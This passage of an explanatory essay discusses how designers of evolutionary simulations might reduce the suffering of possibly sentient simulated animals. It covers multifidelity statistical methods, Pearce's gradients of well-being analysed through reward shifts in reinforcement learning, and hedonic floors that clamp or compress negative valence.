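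Weak coarse models are also more useful to this designer than to an engineer, who has to weigh a model's correlation against the computation it needs. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes this trade-off. Peherstorfer and colleagues tested a coarse model that had a correlation of about 0.72 and needed a tenth of the detailed model's computation. They reported no saving, although their formula predicts a variance about 15 per cent lower. An insentient model with the same correlation could spare slightly more than half of the detailed lives.

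### How much engineers have saved

Peherstorfer and colleagues used a method they call multifidelity Monte Carlo to estimate how far a damaged plate bends on average when its thickness, load and extent of damage are uncertain. They combined a detailed model with two faster ones and matched the accuracy of the detailed model alone in about a ten-thousandth of the time. Only about one run in 740,000 used the detailed model.

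However, they had already run the detailed model 1,000 times to build one of the coarse models and 256 times to build the other. Both had correlations above 0.99 with the detailed model, and correlations that high may be hard to achieve for animals that learn. If each detailed run had been a life, building the coarse models could have caused far more suffering than correcting them. A designer should therefore count the lives used to build a coarse model, and has a reason to prefer equations based on existing data.

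Adding more coarse models to this method mainly saves computing. If coarse runs took no computing, the number of detailed lives needed would depend only on the coarse model most highly correlated with the detailed one.

### Correcting a whole range of conditions

A researcher may want to correct the coarse model in every valley, from the driest to the lushest, instead of correcting one average. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to do this in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), which they illustrated with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) writes their model as

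y(x) = η(x, φ) + δ(x) + ε

In a simulation of deer, x could be the amount of food in a valley and y the number of fawns that a deer simulated in detail raises there. The coarse model's prediction is η, which depends on adjustable settings φ, such as the energy a deer uses when it runs. The discrepancy, δ, is the error that remains with the best settings, and ε is random noise.

The method usually treats δ as a Gaussian process, the kind of model that many surrogates use. If the coarse model predicts 0.5 fawns too many in a dry valley and 0.1 too many in a lush one, the Gaussian process might subtract about 0.3 in a valley halfway between them. In a valley unlike either, it would subtract almost nothing, and its uncertainty would be large.

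*Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to cell movement and compares four ways of calibrating the model, the simplest of which ignores the discrepancy. The saving is harder to express as a number of runs than with a control variate, because the correction is better in some conditions than in others.

Calibration can also give the right predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose the coarse model leaves out parasites, which make deer lose weight. Calibration might compensate by making running more tiring than it really is. The predictions would be accurate until wolves became faster, and then the simulated deer would starve too easily. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) reports that the method is unstable for finding the settings but more robust for predicting results. According to *Bayesian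 Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), earlier work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that the only way to reduce this bias in the settings is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. Leaving the discrepancy out can make the estimates both biased and overconfident.

Recording more about each detailed life can help correct the coarse simulation. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several outputs or operating conditions to distinguish the effects of the settings from the discrepancy. For example, a researcher could record each deer's weight, the distance it runs and its number of parasites without simulating any more deer. But some repetition is still necessary, because a deer that does badly in the detailed simulation may just have been unlucky. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*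 (2020) notes that if the real process is random, researchers can't treat the discrepancy as fixed.

### Checking only some of the coarse results

Researchers sometimes use simulations to infer the causes of a known result. Suppose fossils show how quickly deer evolved longer legs, and a researcher wants to know how many wolves there were. In approximate Bayesian computation, a program runs simulations with many randomly chosen numbers of wolves and keeps the numbers that produce something close to the fossils. If every run needs a detailed population, this could involve an enormous number of simulated lives.

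Prescott and Baker (2018), in *Multifidelity Approximate Bayesian Computation*, reduce the number of detailed runs by running the coarse model first and checking only some of its results with the detailed model. In one example, the best plan was to check a quarter of the values that the coarse model accepted and 12 per cent of those it rejected. The checked results carry extra weight to make up for the unchecked ones. Suppose the coarse model wrongly accepts four values. On average, the program checks one of them and gives it a weight of −3, while the other three keep a weight of 1 each. The weights add up to zero, which is the correct total because all four values should have been rejected.

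In a test on a network of three genes that switch one another off, checking only some of the coarse results against detailed runs reduced the variance of three estimates by 32, 70 and 44 per cent for the same computing time, even though a coarse run took as much as 17 per cent of the time of a detailed one. If suffering replaces computing time in the paper's formula, the formula implies that the program should check a value half as often when the detailed run would contain four times as much suffering, other things being equal.

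Rare disagreements between the models can make the estimate unreliable. Prescott and Baker also simulated a virus infecting cells, with a coarse model that was nearly always right. When they used sets of only 1,000 pairs of runs to decide how often to check the coarse model, some sets contained no mistakes of one kind, so the program cut the check rate for that kind to its minimum of 1 per cent. If a later check found such a mistake, that result got a weight of 100 or −99 and could outweigh the rest. Using 100,000 pairs reduced this problem but took 132 hours to run.

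Related methods are already used in population genetics and reinforcement learning. Buzbas and Rosenberg, whom Prescott and Baker cite, ran a small number of population-genetic simulations and fitted a statistical model to stand in for the rest. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses control variates to combine simulators of different accuracy to train agents. These agents learn instead of evolving, but a detailed simulation of animals would also have to account for learning.

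### When ten lives are too few

The researcher can't estimate r without running some organisms in both models. If ten pairs show a correlation of 0.95, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the results follow a normal distribution. The researcher might then need anywhere from three to 37 detailed lives. The final estimate can include these trial lives, though using the same lives to choose the weight adds a small bias.

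The correlation can also fall as the organisms evolve. Suppose it drops from 0.95 to 0.5 after 500 generations because the deer have learned to hide and the coarse model doesn't include hiding. If the researcher runs ten new pairs but keeps the old weight, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.31 standard deviations, about what ten detailed lives would give without a coarse model. Reusing the old correction with no new pairs is worse. If the coarse model now overestimates food by 30 units, subtracting the original 12 leaves an error of 18 units, which the researcher can't detect by running the coarse model more times.

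Running ten new pairs every ten generations would add 1,000 detailed lives to a run of 1,000 generations, or at most 800,000 felt life-steps, a thousandth of the original maximum. But by the Price equation, selection depends on how fitness varies with a trait, so correcting average fitness alone won't make the coarse population evolve correctly. The researcher can estimate this relationship by also averaging fitness multiplied by the trait, with a control variate for that average too.

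Sometimes one result requires many lives. If wolves hunt in packs of eight and the researcher wants to know how much a pack catches, ten results require 80 wolves. If the question is how often good eyesight evolves, each result requires a whole world. If the answer is about 20 per cent and the researcher will accept a standard error of 4 percentage points, this takes 100 detailed worlds, or ten if r is 0.95. Ten worlds the size of the example run still contain ten million lives. A correlation that high also seems unlikely, because an early mutation that spreads in only one of the models can make the two histories diverge.

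Rare outcomes require even more detailed runs. If something evolves in one world in 1,000, estimating its frequency to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 detailed worlds, and nearly 10,000 even with an r of 0.95. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes a method that uses many coarse runs to find the conditions in which the outcome appears, then draws more of the detailed runs from those conditions. The runs are weighted to correct for the oversampling. For example, if small islands make up 1 per cent of worlds but half of the detailed runs, each island run counts as 0.02 of a run and every other run as 1.98. This can save many runs if the coarse model roughly identifies the right conditions. It would be little help with an innovation like citrate use in *E. coli*, which depended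 on an earlier mutation that nobody had noticed.

Like a surrogate's predictions, a corrected average leaves no record of any particular animal's life. Prescott and Baker's weights show this clearly, since a history that counts −3 times can't be treated as a typical one. In research on feeling, an insentient coarse model has no valence to compare with that of the detailed animals. The comparison could only use something related, such as how long animals go without food.

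### Which lives should run in detail?

If a designer runs only pleasant lives in detail, the result will be biased. Suppose half of all deer live in a mild valley and raise three fawns each, and the other half live in a harsh valley and raise one. The true average is 2. If the coarse model is right about the mild valley but predicts 1.5 fawns in the harsh one, detailed lives from the mild valley will show no error, and the average will still be 2.25 after correction.

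The designer can still choose fewer harsh lives, as long as the sample includes some and each valley keeps its proper weight in the average. Peherstorfer and colleagues state a similar condition for their uneven sampling, which stays unbiased if every case that can occur has some chance of being selected. The best number of lives to choose from each group is proportional to the group's share of the population times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the suffering in one of its lives.

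Suppose a life in the harsh valley contains nine times as much suffering as one in the mild valley, and the results have the same standard deviation in both. Without a coarse model, reaching a standard error of one tenth of that standard deviation takes either 50 lives from each valley or about 33 harsh lives and 100 mild ones. If a mild life contains 1 unit of suffering, the second option reduces the total from 500 units to about 400, although it raises the number of lives from 100 to 133. A coarse model would reduce both totals, but if it is less accurate in the harsh valley, the designer will need a larger share of harsh lives.

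Researchers can also reuse each detailed life. If the program stores an organism's genome, surroundings, random numbers and results, they can test every later coarse model against that life without simulating it again. Other laboratories could use the stored lives too, provided they study the same kind of organism in the same conditions.

### May a few suffer to spare many?

Running ten typical lives in place of 100 causes a tenth of the suffering, so someone who wants to minimise total suffering will prefer it. But in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that the suffering of different individuals adds up to something worse, since nobody experiences the total. Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that benefits to others can't justify harming animals in research. If simulated animals can feel and his argument covers them, running ten harmful lives is wrong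 even if they replace a million.

When a researcher simulates ten organisms in detail instead of 100, the ten don't rescue the other 90, which never come into existence. This differs from the usual examples of harming a few to save many, in which the many already exist. Whether the researcher has sacrificed the ten depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the researcher was going to run all 100 and instead runs a random ten of them, those ten have much the same lives as they would have had anyway, and nobody is worse off. But if the researcher would otherwise have run none, ten organisms suffer so that the researcher can learn something, and not running the other 90 doesn't justify that.

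Reducing total suffering can also make individual lives worse. Suppose one design uses ten lives with 100 units of suffering each, and another uses five especially informative lives with 190 each. The second design reduces the total from 1,000 to 950, but each organism suffers almost twice as much. European law on laboratory animals restricts such trade-offs. Outside exceptional cases, it forbids procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting suffering that cannot be relieved, however few animals they use.

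## Can organisms adapt through degrees of well-being instead of pain?

An organism with plenty of food, no predators and a painless death could still suffer from the signals by which it learns what to avoid. Pearce thinks pleasant signals could serve the same function. He proposes that organisms be guided by gradients of well-being, meaning differences between better and worse positive states, and never by pain. Under this proposal, a deer with a broken leg would still feel good, but less so than usual, and the difference would be enough to make it rest.

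### Guidance by differences

Pearce, who argues for abolishing suffering in HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, accepts that unpleasant feelings were useful. According to HedWeb's *Abolitionist project*, each core emotion had a signalling role in our evolutionary past and promoted behaviour that helped our ancestors' genes spread. But Pearce thinks something else could do the signalling, and HedWeb's *Paradise-Engineering and the Post-Darwinian Transition* calls the replacement "a motivational system based on heritable gradients of bliss".

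The argument is that an animal choosing between two actions only has to feel better about one than the other. It doesn't matter where the two feelings lie on the scale of well-being, just as a thermostat works equally well in degrees Celsius or in kelvins, which never go below zero. Constant bliss would fail, because an animal that felt equally good about eating and starving would have no reason to eat. The organisms Pearce proposes would therefore feel better at some times than at others, but they would always feel good.

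Differences in people's usual moods give some support to the idea that organisms could adapt through degrees of well-being. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* reports Pearce's observation that some people are severely depressed all their lives while others are almost always cheerful. It adds that people whose moods settle at different levels can usually still hold down jobs. So a person's range of moods can shift somewhat and still guide behaviour. However, cheerful people still scream when they burn themselves, so they don't show that the whole range could be positive.

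### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning offers a precise version of the argument. A learning agent usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. If its discount factor, γ, is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 9, and one on the step after that as 8.1. The value of a situation is the sum of all the discounted rewards the agent can expect from there. If a designer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, every value rises by

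c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Because every value rises by the same amount, the best action in each situation stays the best.

Suppose a deer gets a reward of −3 per step on a hot hillside and −1 per step in the shade. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying on the hillside forever has a value of −30 and staying in the shade has a value of −10. If the designer adds 4 to every reward, the deer gets 1 per step on the hillside and 3 in the shade, and the values become 10 and 30. Both have risen by 40, so the shade is still better by 20. Tomasik shows that the same holds without discounting if an agent always lives for exactly T steps, since adding c to every reward raises the total for every possible life by Tc.

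Shifting all feelings up by the same amount preserves the differences between them, so the organism can still tell which injury is worse. Setting all negative values to zero would instead make a burn and a broken leg feel the same.

### When a life can end

The result no longer holds if the agent's choices affect how long its life or task lasts. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it spends in a maze, and the exit is ten steps away. Its best option is to go straight to the exit, for a total of −10. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, each step in the maze earns 1 point. Leaving after ten steps then earns 10 points, while wandering for 1,000 steps earns 1,000, so an agent that was meant to feel good about escaping learns never to leave.

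Death is an exit of this kind. Suppose a deer can feed in a meadow or a wood. In the meadow its average reward is 3 per step, and it has a 2 per cent chance of dying on each step. In the wood its average reward is 1 per step, with a 1 per cent chance of dying. It can expect a total reward of 150 over 50 steps in the meadow and 100 over 100 steps in the wood, so it chooses the meadow. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the expected totals become 250 in the meadow and 300 in the wood. The deer now prefers the wood, although neither the food nor the danger has changed.

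A uniform shift therefore makes mortal organisms more averse to death and to risk, at least if they can take the danger into account. Tomasik notes that an agent can't learn the value of death from experience, because it learns nothing afterwards. A deer would have to foresee the danger or inherit a sense of it.

The designer can cancel the effect by also giving the exit a value of c/(1 − γ), which is 200 when c is 2 and γ is 0.99. Every route through the maze then gains 200, however long it takes, and the agent leaves as quickly as before. For the deer, the correction means giving death the same value as 2 points per step forever. The deer would then make the same decisions as the original deer, including any decision to risk its life for food.

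### Learning from disappointment

An agent also has to discover the best actions, and disappointment can help it do so. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) placed agents in a small grid where food gave a reward of 1, poison gave −1 and most squares gave 0. Some agents learned from these rewards directly. Others first subtracted a fixed aspiration level from each reward, so with a level of 0.9, food was worth only 0.1 and an empty square −0.9. A third kind subtracted the reward they had come to expect, a form of habituation.

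Over lives of 2,500 steps, the best agents that learned directly from the rewards earned an average of about 1,320 points from the grid, and the best agents with aspirations earned about 2,100. The aspirations encouraged exploration because agents gave empty squares a negative value after visiting them. Unvisited squares still had their starting value of zero, so they looked better.

Disappointment helped even more when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents without aspirations or habituation averaged 840 points, those with aspirations 2,670, and those with both 2,850. In a simplified version with four squares, an agent that learned directly from the rewards would eventually value the food square at 100, and it took a long time to give up on that square after the food had gone. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 would value it at only 5, and it soon left. (The difference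 of 95 is 0.95/(1 − γ), with γ at 0.99.)

Dubey and colleagues define an agent's happiness as the reward it receives after any subtraction, and they admit that this definition is very simple. By this measure, the most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. But very high aspirations didn't help. In a larger grid, where eating sent an agent back to the start, some agents with aspirations came to value the start so negatively that they avoided the food.

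Very low aspirations also caused problems. An aspiration level of −0.1 adds 0.1 to every reward, so an empty square feels slightly good. Dubey and colleagues expect such an agent to keep visiting empty squares and probably never find the food. This seems to count against Pearce's proposal, since his organisms would be pleased with everything.

But the agent stops exploring only because unvisited squares still start at zero. The designer can raise the starting values too, by k = c/(1 − γ). Many agents learn from the prediction error, the difference between how well things turned out and what the agent expected. If r is the reward, V the value of the agent's current situation and V′ the value of the next one, the prediction error after the change is

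(r + c) + γ(V′ + k) − (V + k) = r + γV′ − V

which is what it was before, because c + γk − k is zero. With c at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, every unvisited square would start at 10, and the agent would explore exactly as it did before the shift. An agent can therefore get the benefits of disappointment without any negative rewards. The match may need to be exact. Dubey and colleagues also compared aspirations with optimistic starting values, and concluded that one can't be reduced to the other.

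### Happiness in evolving foragers

The previous agents learned but didn't evolve. In *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, Gao and Edelman (2016) let populations of 400 agents evolve on maps of 200 by 200 squares. On the four kinds of map, food was scattered and scarce, scattered and moderately common, patchy and moderately common, or patchy and abundant. At the end of each generation, the better-fed half had offspring in proportion to their fitness, which was the food they had eaten minus the energy they had used. The program then ended the whole generation. They repeated each experiment ten times.

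Each agent had a momentary happiness, which depended on finding food and on how it was doing compared with eight other agents. It also had a longer-term happiness, based on its recent momentary happiness and on whether that was rising or falling. Its motivation was a weighted average of the two. When its motivation was higher than its past average, the agent explored farther away. Otherwise, it stayed closer.

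The traits that did best depended on the food supply:

- When food was scarce, agents motivated mainly by long-term happiness took over. When it was abundant, those motivated by momentary happiness did.
- Agents that got a bigger boost from finding food did better, especially when it was scarce.
- Comparing themselves with others helped agents when food was scarce and held them back when it was abundant, although the paper's abstract suggests the opposite.
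- A longer memory for past happiness helped when food was scarce, but this advantage disappeared when it was abundant.

The experiments most relevant to Pearce compared two kinds of agent. For one kind, rises in happiness counted four times as much as falls, and for the other kind, falls counted four times as much as rises. Agents that gave more weight to rises won on all four maps. The researchers then added poison, which reduced an agent's fitness by one unit per item. When 10 per cent of the items were poisonous, the results hardly changed. When 70 per cent were poisonous, agents that gave more weight to falls won on all four maps. (The paper is inconsistent about which label belongs to which kind of agent, but its written summary is clear.)

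So an organism may need to respond more strongly to setbacks when its world is full of dangers. But this doesn't show that it needs pain, because both kinds of agent responded to falls in happiness and the researchers never tested a population without negative states. The agents also couldn't learn, so the experiments can't show whether pain teaches better than pleasure. Nor can the model distinguish pain from milder pleasure. Each agent compared its motivation with its own past average, so adding 10 to every motivation would have raised the average by 10 and left the agent's behavior unchanged.

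Agarwal and Edelman later cited these simulations as suggesting that positive feelings alone motivate an agent less well than a mix of positive and negative ones, but this claim goes beyond what the experiments showed.

In *The Evolution of Pain* (2007), Alberto Acerbi and Domenico Parisi simulated artificial organisms that evolved to stop looking for food when they received a signal that their bodies were damaged, because rest helped them heal. In another simulation, the signal itself evolved. Selection can therefore produce a damage signal, but this one was only an input to a small neural network. The results don't show whether the signal had to feel bad, or whether a drop from great comfort to mild comfort would have worked.

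### People who feel little or no pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain show how dangerous it is to feel no pain at all. James Cox, Frank Reimann and colleagues described six of them, from related families in northern Pakistan, in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006). None of the six had ever felt pain, though they could feel touch and tell warm from cold. All of them had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and most had suffered fractures or bone infections. The researchers had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms in street performances, but before they could examine him, he died after jumping off a roof.

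These people have no pain signal and nothing in its place, so their injuries don't refute Pearce. The surgeon Paul Brand came closer to testing a replacement. His leprosy patients had lost the feeling in their hands and feet and kept injuring them. As he recounts in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), written with Philip Yancey, his team made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or a light. Patients often noticed the warning and carried on anyway. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched the device off when they wanted to do something that would trigger it. Brand concluded that a warning had to be unpleasant and beyond the patient's control.

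Pearce wrote on HedWeb in 2025 that "smart neuroprostheses and/or gradients of bliss" should replace pain. Brand's experience is a problem for the first suggestion, because a prosthesis that only provides information might be as easy to ignore as his lights. Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, makes a similar point about computer games. Players can ignore a display of their character's health, but not if the game connects it to their own vital organs.

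In a simulation, the designer can make a warning impossible to ignore without making it hurt. For example, the simulation could prevent a deer from putting its full weight on an injured leg. The deer might be frustrated, but it wouldn't have to feel the injury. This works for injuries the designer has anticipated, but it helps less with new dangers, which the animal has to weigh against other things it wants.

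Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is the best-known example of someone who lives well with very little pain. Abdella Habib, Andrei Okorokov and colleagues reported in 2019 that she had a newly discovered DNA deletion and a common variant of a nearby gene. She also had high levels of a natural substance related to those in cannabis, and hardly any anxiety. She had needed little pain relief after normally painful surgery, and doctors found severe damage to her hip that had caused her no pain. She had often cut or burned herself without feeling it, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She reached her sixties, so a person can survive with much less pain than usual, but she had access to hospitals and didn't have to escape predators. A wild animal that noticed its injuries so late would probably leave fewer offspring.

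Research on learning is also mixed. According to Reducing Suffering, early studies found that rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. One explanation is that punishment is more informative when there are only two options, because the animal can infer that the other one was right. A study of people sorting things into four categories found no difference between negative and positive feedback. But bees learn faster when they are punished for wrong choices as well as rewarded for right ones. Removing punishment might therefore slow learning, unless smaller rewards can take its place.

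### Does autonomy require suffering?

Thomas Metzinger, whom Agarwal and Edelman quote, wrote in 2017 that "suffering is necessary for autonomous self-motivation" and for truly intelligent behaviour. He describes suffering as a class of conscious states that we would avoid if we had any choice. On this account, suffering involves a loss of control as well as a bad feeling. An autonomous system has to motivate itself, and a state it can't end at will gives it a strong motive to act.

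Agarwal and Edelman take from Metzinger's work four ways to prevent a conscious system from suffering:

| Option | What changes | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the self-model | The system no longer represents itself as a self | Loses the benefits of consciousness |
| Remove negative valence | No experience feels bad | The system needs preferences about its experiences |
| Make the self-model visible as a model | The system knows that its "self" is a representation, as a lucid dreamer knows that the dream isn't real | Too much information about its own processing would slow it down |
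| Change what the system identifies with | It identifies with bare awareness instead of its self-model | Promising |

With gradients of well-being, Pearce's organisms would have no negative valence but would still feel better when they succeeded than when they failed. That difference is enough for a preference, so the proposal meets the requirement behind Agarwal and Edelman's rejection of removing negative valence, which is that a system has to prefer achieving its goals to failing. Their objection works against organisms that feel neutral or equally blissful about everything. It would also defeat Pearce's proposal if, as Metzinger thinks, only suffering could provide enough drive.

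Agarwal and Edelman favour an option that resembles what some Buddhist meditators aim for, in which the system would still have bad feelings but wouldn't experience them as happening to itself. They suggest building in a signal of simple wakefulness and training the system to attend to it. They also suggest a change to reinforcement learning, where many systems contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which judges the results. If the system regarded the critic as part of itself, it would see where its bad feelings came from and that they could end as it made progress. Agarwal and Edelman think this might lessen its suffering, though not if its goals were impossible to reach.

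Edelman has since withdrawn his support for changing what a system identifies with. He now thinks it may be impossible to separate consciousness from suffering without greatly changing what consciousness feels like or how well it works, and he supports Metzinger's proposed moratorium on building conscious AI. He points out that people normally breathe without much awareness, but feel overwhelming panic when they start to suffocate, because they have to act at once. He also argues that a self-model helps a system work out which of its parts deserve credit or blame, and that a system that never blames any part of itself for mistakes would learn badly. His argument is strongest for emergencies, which a designer can make rarer by removing predators and famine. Losing some of the ability to cope with a crisis might then do little harm.

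### How evolution might respond

Even if gradients of well-being work in the first generation, selection might change them. Edelman warns that a capacity for pain may emerge in systems that undergo selection and inherit modifications, even if nobody builds it in. He draws on a theory by Oren Kolodny and colleagues, in which different parts of a mind compete to control behaviour by staking a limited supply of confidence. Success restores the supply, and the theory identifies pain with losing it. If such a system is useful, it could evolve in an organism whose designers gave it only positive rewards.

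A designer can keep the reward scale out of the genome, or let it evolve only above zero. Selection could still change the differences between rewards, and might repair some of the damage caused by adding the same amount to every reward. Suppose a simulated salmon loses 1 per step on a ten-step journey upstream, gains 50 in one step of spawning, and dies, for a total of 40. Staying at sea would give it 0.2 per step for 100 steps, a total of 20, so it swims upstream. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the journey and spawning total 51 and staying at sea totals 120, so the salmon would stay at sea and leave no offspring. But a salmon with a mutation that raised the reward for spawning above 120 would swim upstream and breed, and its genes would spread.

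The repaired population would eventually behave much like the original, but this might take many generations, and the population could die out first. An engineer wouldn't mind the transition if it led to a good design. But it could badly distort an estimate of how often risky behaviour evolves, such as mothers fighting off predators, because the shifted animals start out more cautious. Checking a reconstruction of real animals would be harder still, since nobody knows where the zero point of well-being lies for a living salmon.

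Researchers could also use gradients of well-being to study how pleasures evolve, or whether animals do better with strong or weak feelings. To find out whether selection favours pain, though, they would have to let well-being fall below zero and see where it settled. If only differences in well-being affect behaviour in a task, the level might drift, and researchers could learn nothing from its final value about whether pain is useful.

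### Where is zero?

All of this assumes that an organism with positive rewards feels good, which may be false. Tomasik points out that computers store negative numbers as just another pattern of ones and zeros, without a minus sign. It seems absurd that a different pattern could turn agony into bliss when the agent behaves exactly the same. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who imagined a robot whose feelings had all moved up the scale. If the robot behaved as before, it would still yell for help when injured, so it would still seem to be in pain.

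Reducing Suffering recounts that Schubert also considered other ways pleasure could replace pain. If the robot enjoyed nursing an injured leg, it would try to get injured. If it enjoyed avoiding injury, it would look for dangerous situations to escape from. If it felt happier the safer it was, it might neglect an injury it already had. Schubert thought this last problem might be solvable, but not easily.

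Feelings may depend on how results compare with expectations. If a deer expects a reward of 5 and gets 2, its prediction error is −3. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, the deer expects 15 and gets 12, so the error is still −3. As long as the deer's starting expectations are raised to match the shift, every prediction error stays the same. If the deer's feelings consist of these errors, the shift doesn't make it feel any better.

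Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) found partial support for this by asking players of an economic game how happy they were. According to Gao and Edelman, the best model of the answers combined recent earnings, the rewards players had expected, and the differences between results and expectations (prediction errors). Raising every reward by the same amount would raise earnings and expectations but leave prediction errors unchanged, so the model predicts some relief if people gain from both increases. But a game can't show whether a lifelong rise would keep making people happier or whether they would get used to it. Feeling also probably involves more than prediction errors. Reducing Suffering notes that once a monkey learns that a tone announces juice, its dopamine jumps at the tone, whereas we enjoy a drink mainly while drinking it.

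An alternative is to set zero well-being at the point where an organism is indifferent between having experiences and having none. Tomasik considers this but doubts it, since he would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he would die. If it is right, an uncorrected shift may make the deer better off, because it values its life more, but it also takes fewer risks. Giving death a matching value restores the deer's old behaviour, but it also restores the old point at which the deer would rather be dead, so the shift would no longer have any moral benefit.

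*On Valence* contrasts two other views. The first is that a feeling is a command, either "more of this!" or "less of this!". A deer with a broken leg would then have a positive feeling only if the feeling told it to seek more of the same, which is Schubert's problem again. Carruthers prefers the second view, that a feeling represents how good or bad something is for the organism. On this view, a deer that felt mildly good about its broken leg would be mistaken about its injury, but it wouldn't be suffering.

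The difference might also lie in how brains are built. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so a single system would need a high normal rate to be able to signal harm by firing less, which would use a lot of energy. Reducing Suffering suggests that evolution may have produced separate systems for reward and punishment partly for this reason. A simulated brain doesn't have to save energy this way, so its designer could leave out the punishment system and use one signal that is normally at 60 and falls to 5 when a leg breaks. The deer would then be free of suffering if suffering depends on having a punishment system, but it may still be in agony if suffering depends on what a signal makes the organism do and the fall to 5 produces all the behaviour of agony.

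Another view, which Reducing Suffering connects with Buddhism, is that an agent suffers whenever it craves a change in its state. If this is correct, gradients of well-being can't abolish suffering, because they guide an organism by making it want to be in a better state.

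## Can a limit be set on how bad a simulated life gets?

A designer who doubts that pleasant signals can fully replace pain could allow some pain but prevent the worst of it. The simulation could enforce a hedonic floor, a limit below which an organism's valence cannot fall. With a floor at −5, a deer can still suffer from hunger or a twisted ankle, but nothing that happens to it can feel worse than −5.

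A floor also limits total suffering. The example run contains at most 800 million felt life-steps, so with a floor at −5 the total can't exceed 4 billion, whatever evolves. Without a floor, even one organism's suffering has no known maximum. But a floor doesn't guarantee a tolerable life, since a deer could spend all 800 of its felt steps at −5.

The program can clamp valence by replacing any value below a set minimum with that minimum. It can also compress the negative range, so that worse harms still feel worse but never fall below the minimum. Other options are to limit how long a bad state lasts, or to pause or end a life that has become too bad.

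### Clamping and compression

Suppose a scratch, a night in an icy river and an attack by wolves do 2, 20 and 200 units of harm, and would normally feel like −2, −20 and −200. If valence can't fall below −5, they feel like −2, −5 and −5. A deer trapped between the river and the wolves then has no reason to prefer the river.

Clamping the deer's overall state also keeps it from feeling some improvements. If a cold and hungry deer finds shelter and its total harm falls from 12 to 9, both totals are still beyond the floor, so the deer feels no better and doesn't learn that shelter helps. If each feeling has its own floor instead, the deer notices the shelter, but cold, hunger and a wound can each reach −5 and together add up to −15.

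Compression keeps the harms in order. One way to do it is

felt valence = −5 × (1 − exp(−h/20))

where h is the size of the harm. The table compares this with clamping and with dividing every harm by 40. The last row gives the expected valence of a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 200.

| Harm | No limit | Clamped | Compressed | Divided by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
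| 20 | −20 | −5 | −3.16 | −0.5 |
| 200 | −200 | −5 | −5.00 | −5 |
| 10% chance of 200 | −20 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With no limit, a 10 per cent chance of meeting the wolves is exactly as bad as a certain night in the river. After compression, the 10 per cent chance counts as −0.5 and the night in the river as −3.2, so a deer that chooses by expected valence will risk the wolves, and would do so even if the chance of meeting them were 60 per cent. Clamping has a similar effect, and the deer would accept the 10 per cent risk just to avoid a scratch.

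Any curved scale distorts some choices of this kind. Dividing every feeling by the same number avoids this, as the last column shows. But the designer has to shrink pleasures as well as pains, or the deer will push through thorns for a berry it would once have ignored. The designer also has to know the greatest possible harm in advance. If a harm of 400 turned up, it would feel like −10.

Clamping therefore makes a simulation unsuitable for studying how animals choose between serious dangers. Compression harms such studies less, but it would distort an estimate of how often caution evolves, because the animals start out reckless. Either method may be acceptable to an engineer, provided that a test of the finished robot would show whether it treats a fall off a cliff like a bump.

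### Range and resolution

*The acuity problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two easily confused properties of feelings. Range is how intense the most extreme feeling can be. Resolution, which the post calls acuity, is how many levels of intensity an organism can tell apart. In the post's example, a man called Loïc can feel the slight discomfort of a warm room and the worst agony, but nothing in between. His range is as wide as anyone's, but his resolution is very low.

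The post also describes an ant with two levels of pain. Starving is level 2, while mild hunger and the fear of drowning are level 1. When the mildly hungry ant sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may well risk drowning to get it, much as a clamped deer may choose the wolves. Evolution could raise the fear of drowning to a new level 1.5, or raise it to 2 and make starvation feel like a new level 3. Either change helps the ant choose correctly, but only the second makes its worst pain worse.

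Whether simple animals need extreme pain is disputed. *The acuity problem* compares two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, whose only feeling is pain when they are about to starve. Dolores's pain is unnecessarily severe, while Mildred's is milder but still enough to make her put food first, so both eat. Alonso and Schuck-Paim, whom the post discusses, suggest that severe pain could make an animal neglect other needs, such as drinking, and that it might require a more demanding biology. The post replies that an animal close to death should neglect its other needs, and that nobody knows whether intense feelings take more energy than subtle ones. *Might intense agony be widespread*, from the same debate, accepts that having few distinct levels of pain doesn't imply a narrow range of intensity, but argues that evolutionary reasoning alone doesn't justify assuming by default that simple animals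 feel intense pain.

If Mildred does as well as Dolores, a floor that turned Dolores into Mildred would prevent suffering without making the simulation less scientifically useful. The floor might also be needed, because selection wouldn't remove Dolores's extra pain if it made no difference to her fitness, and the pain could then spread through a simulated population by chance.

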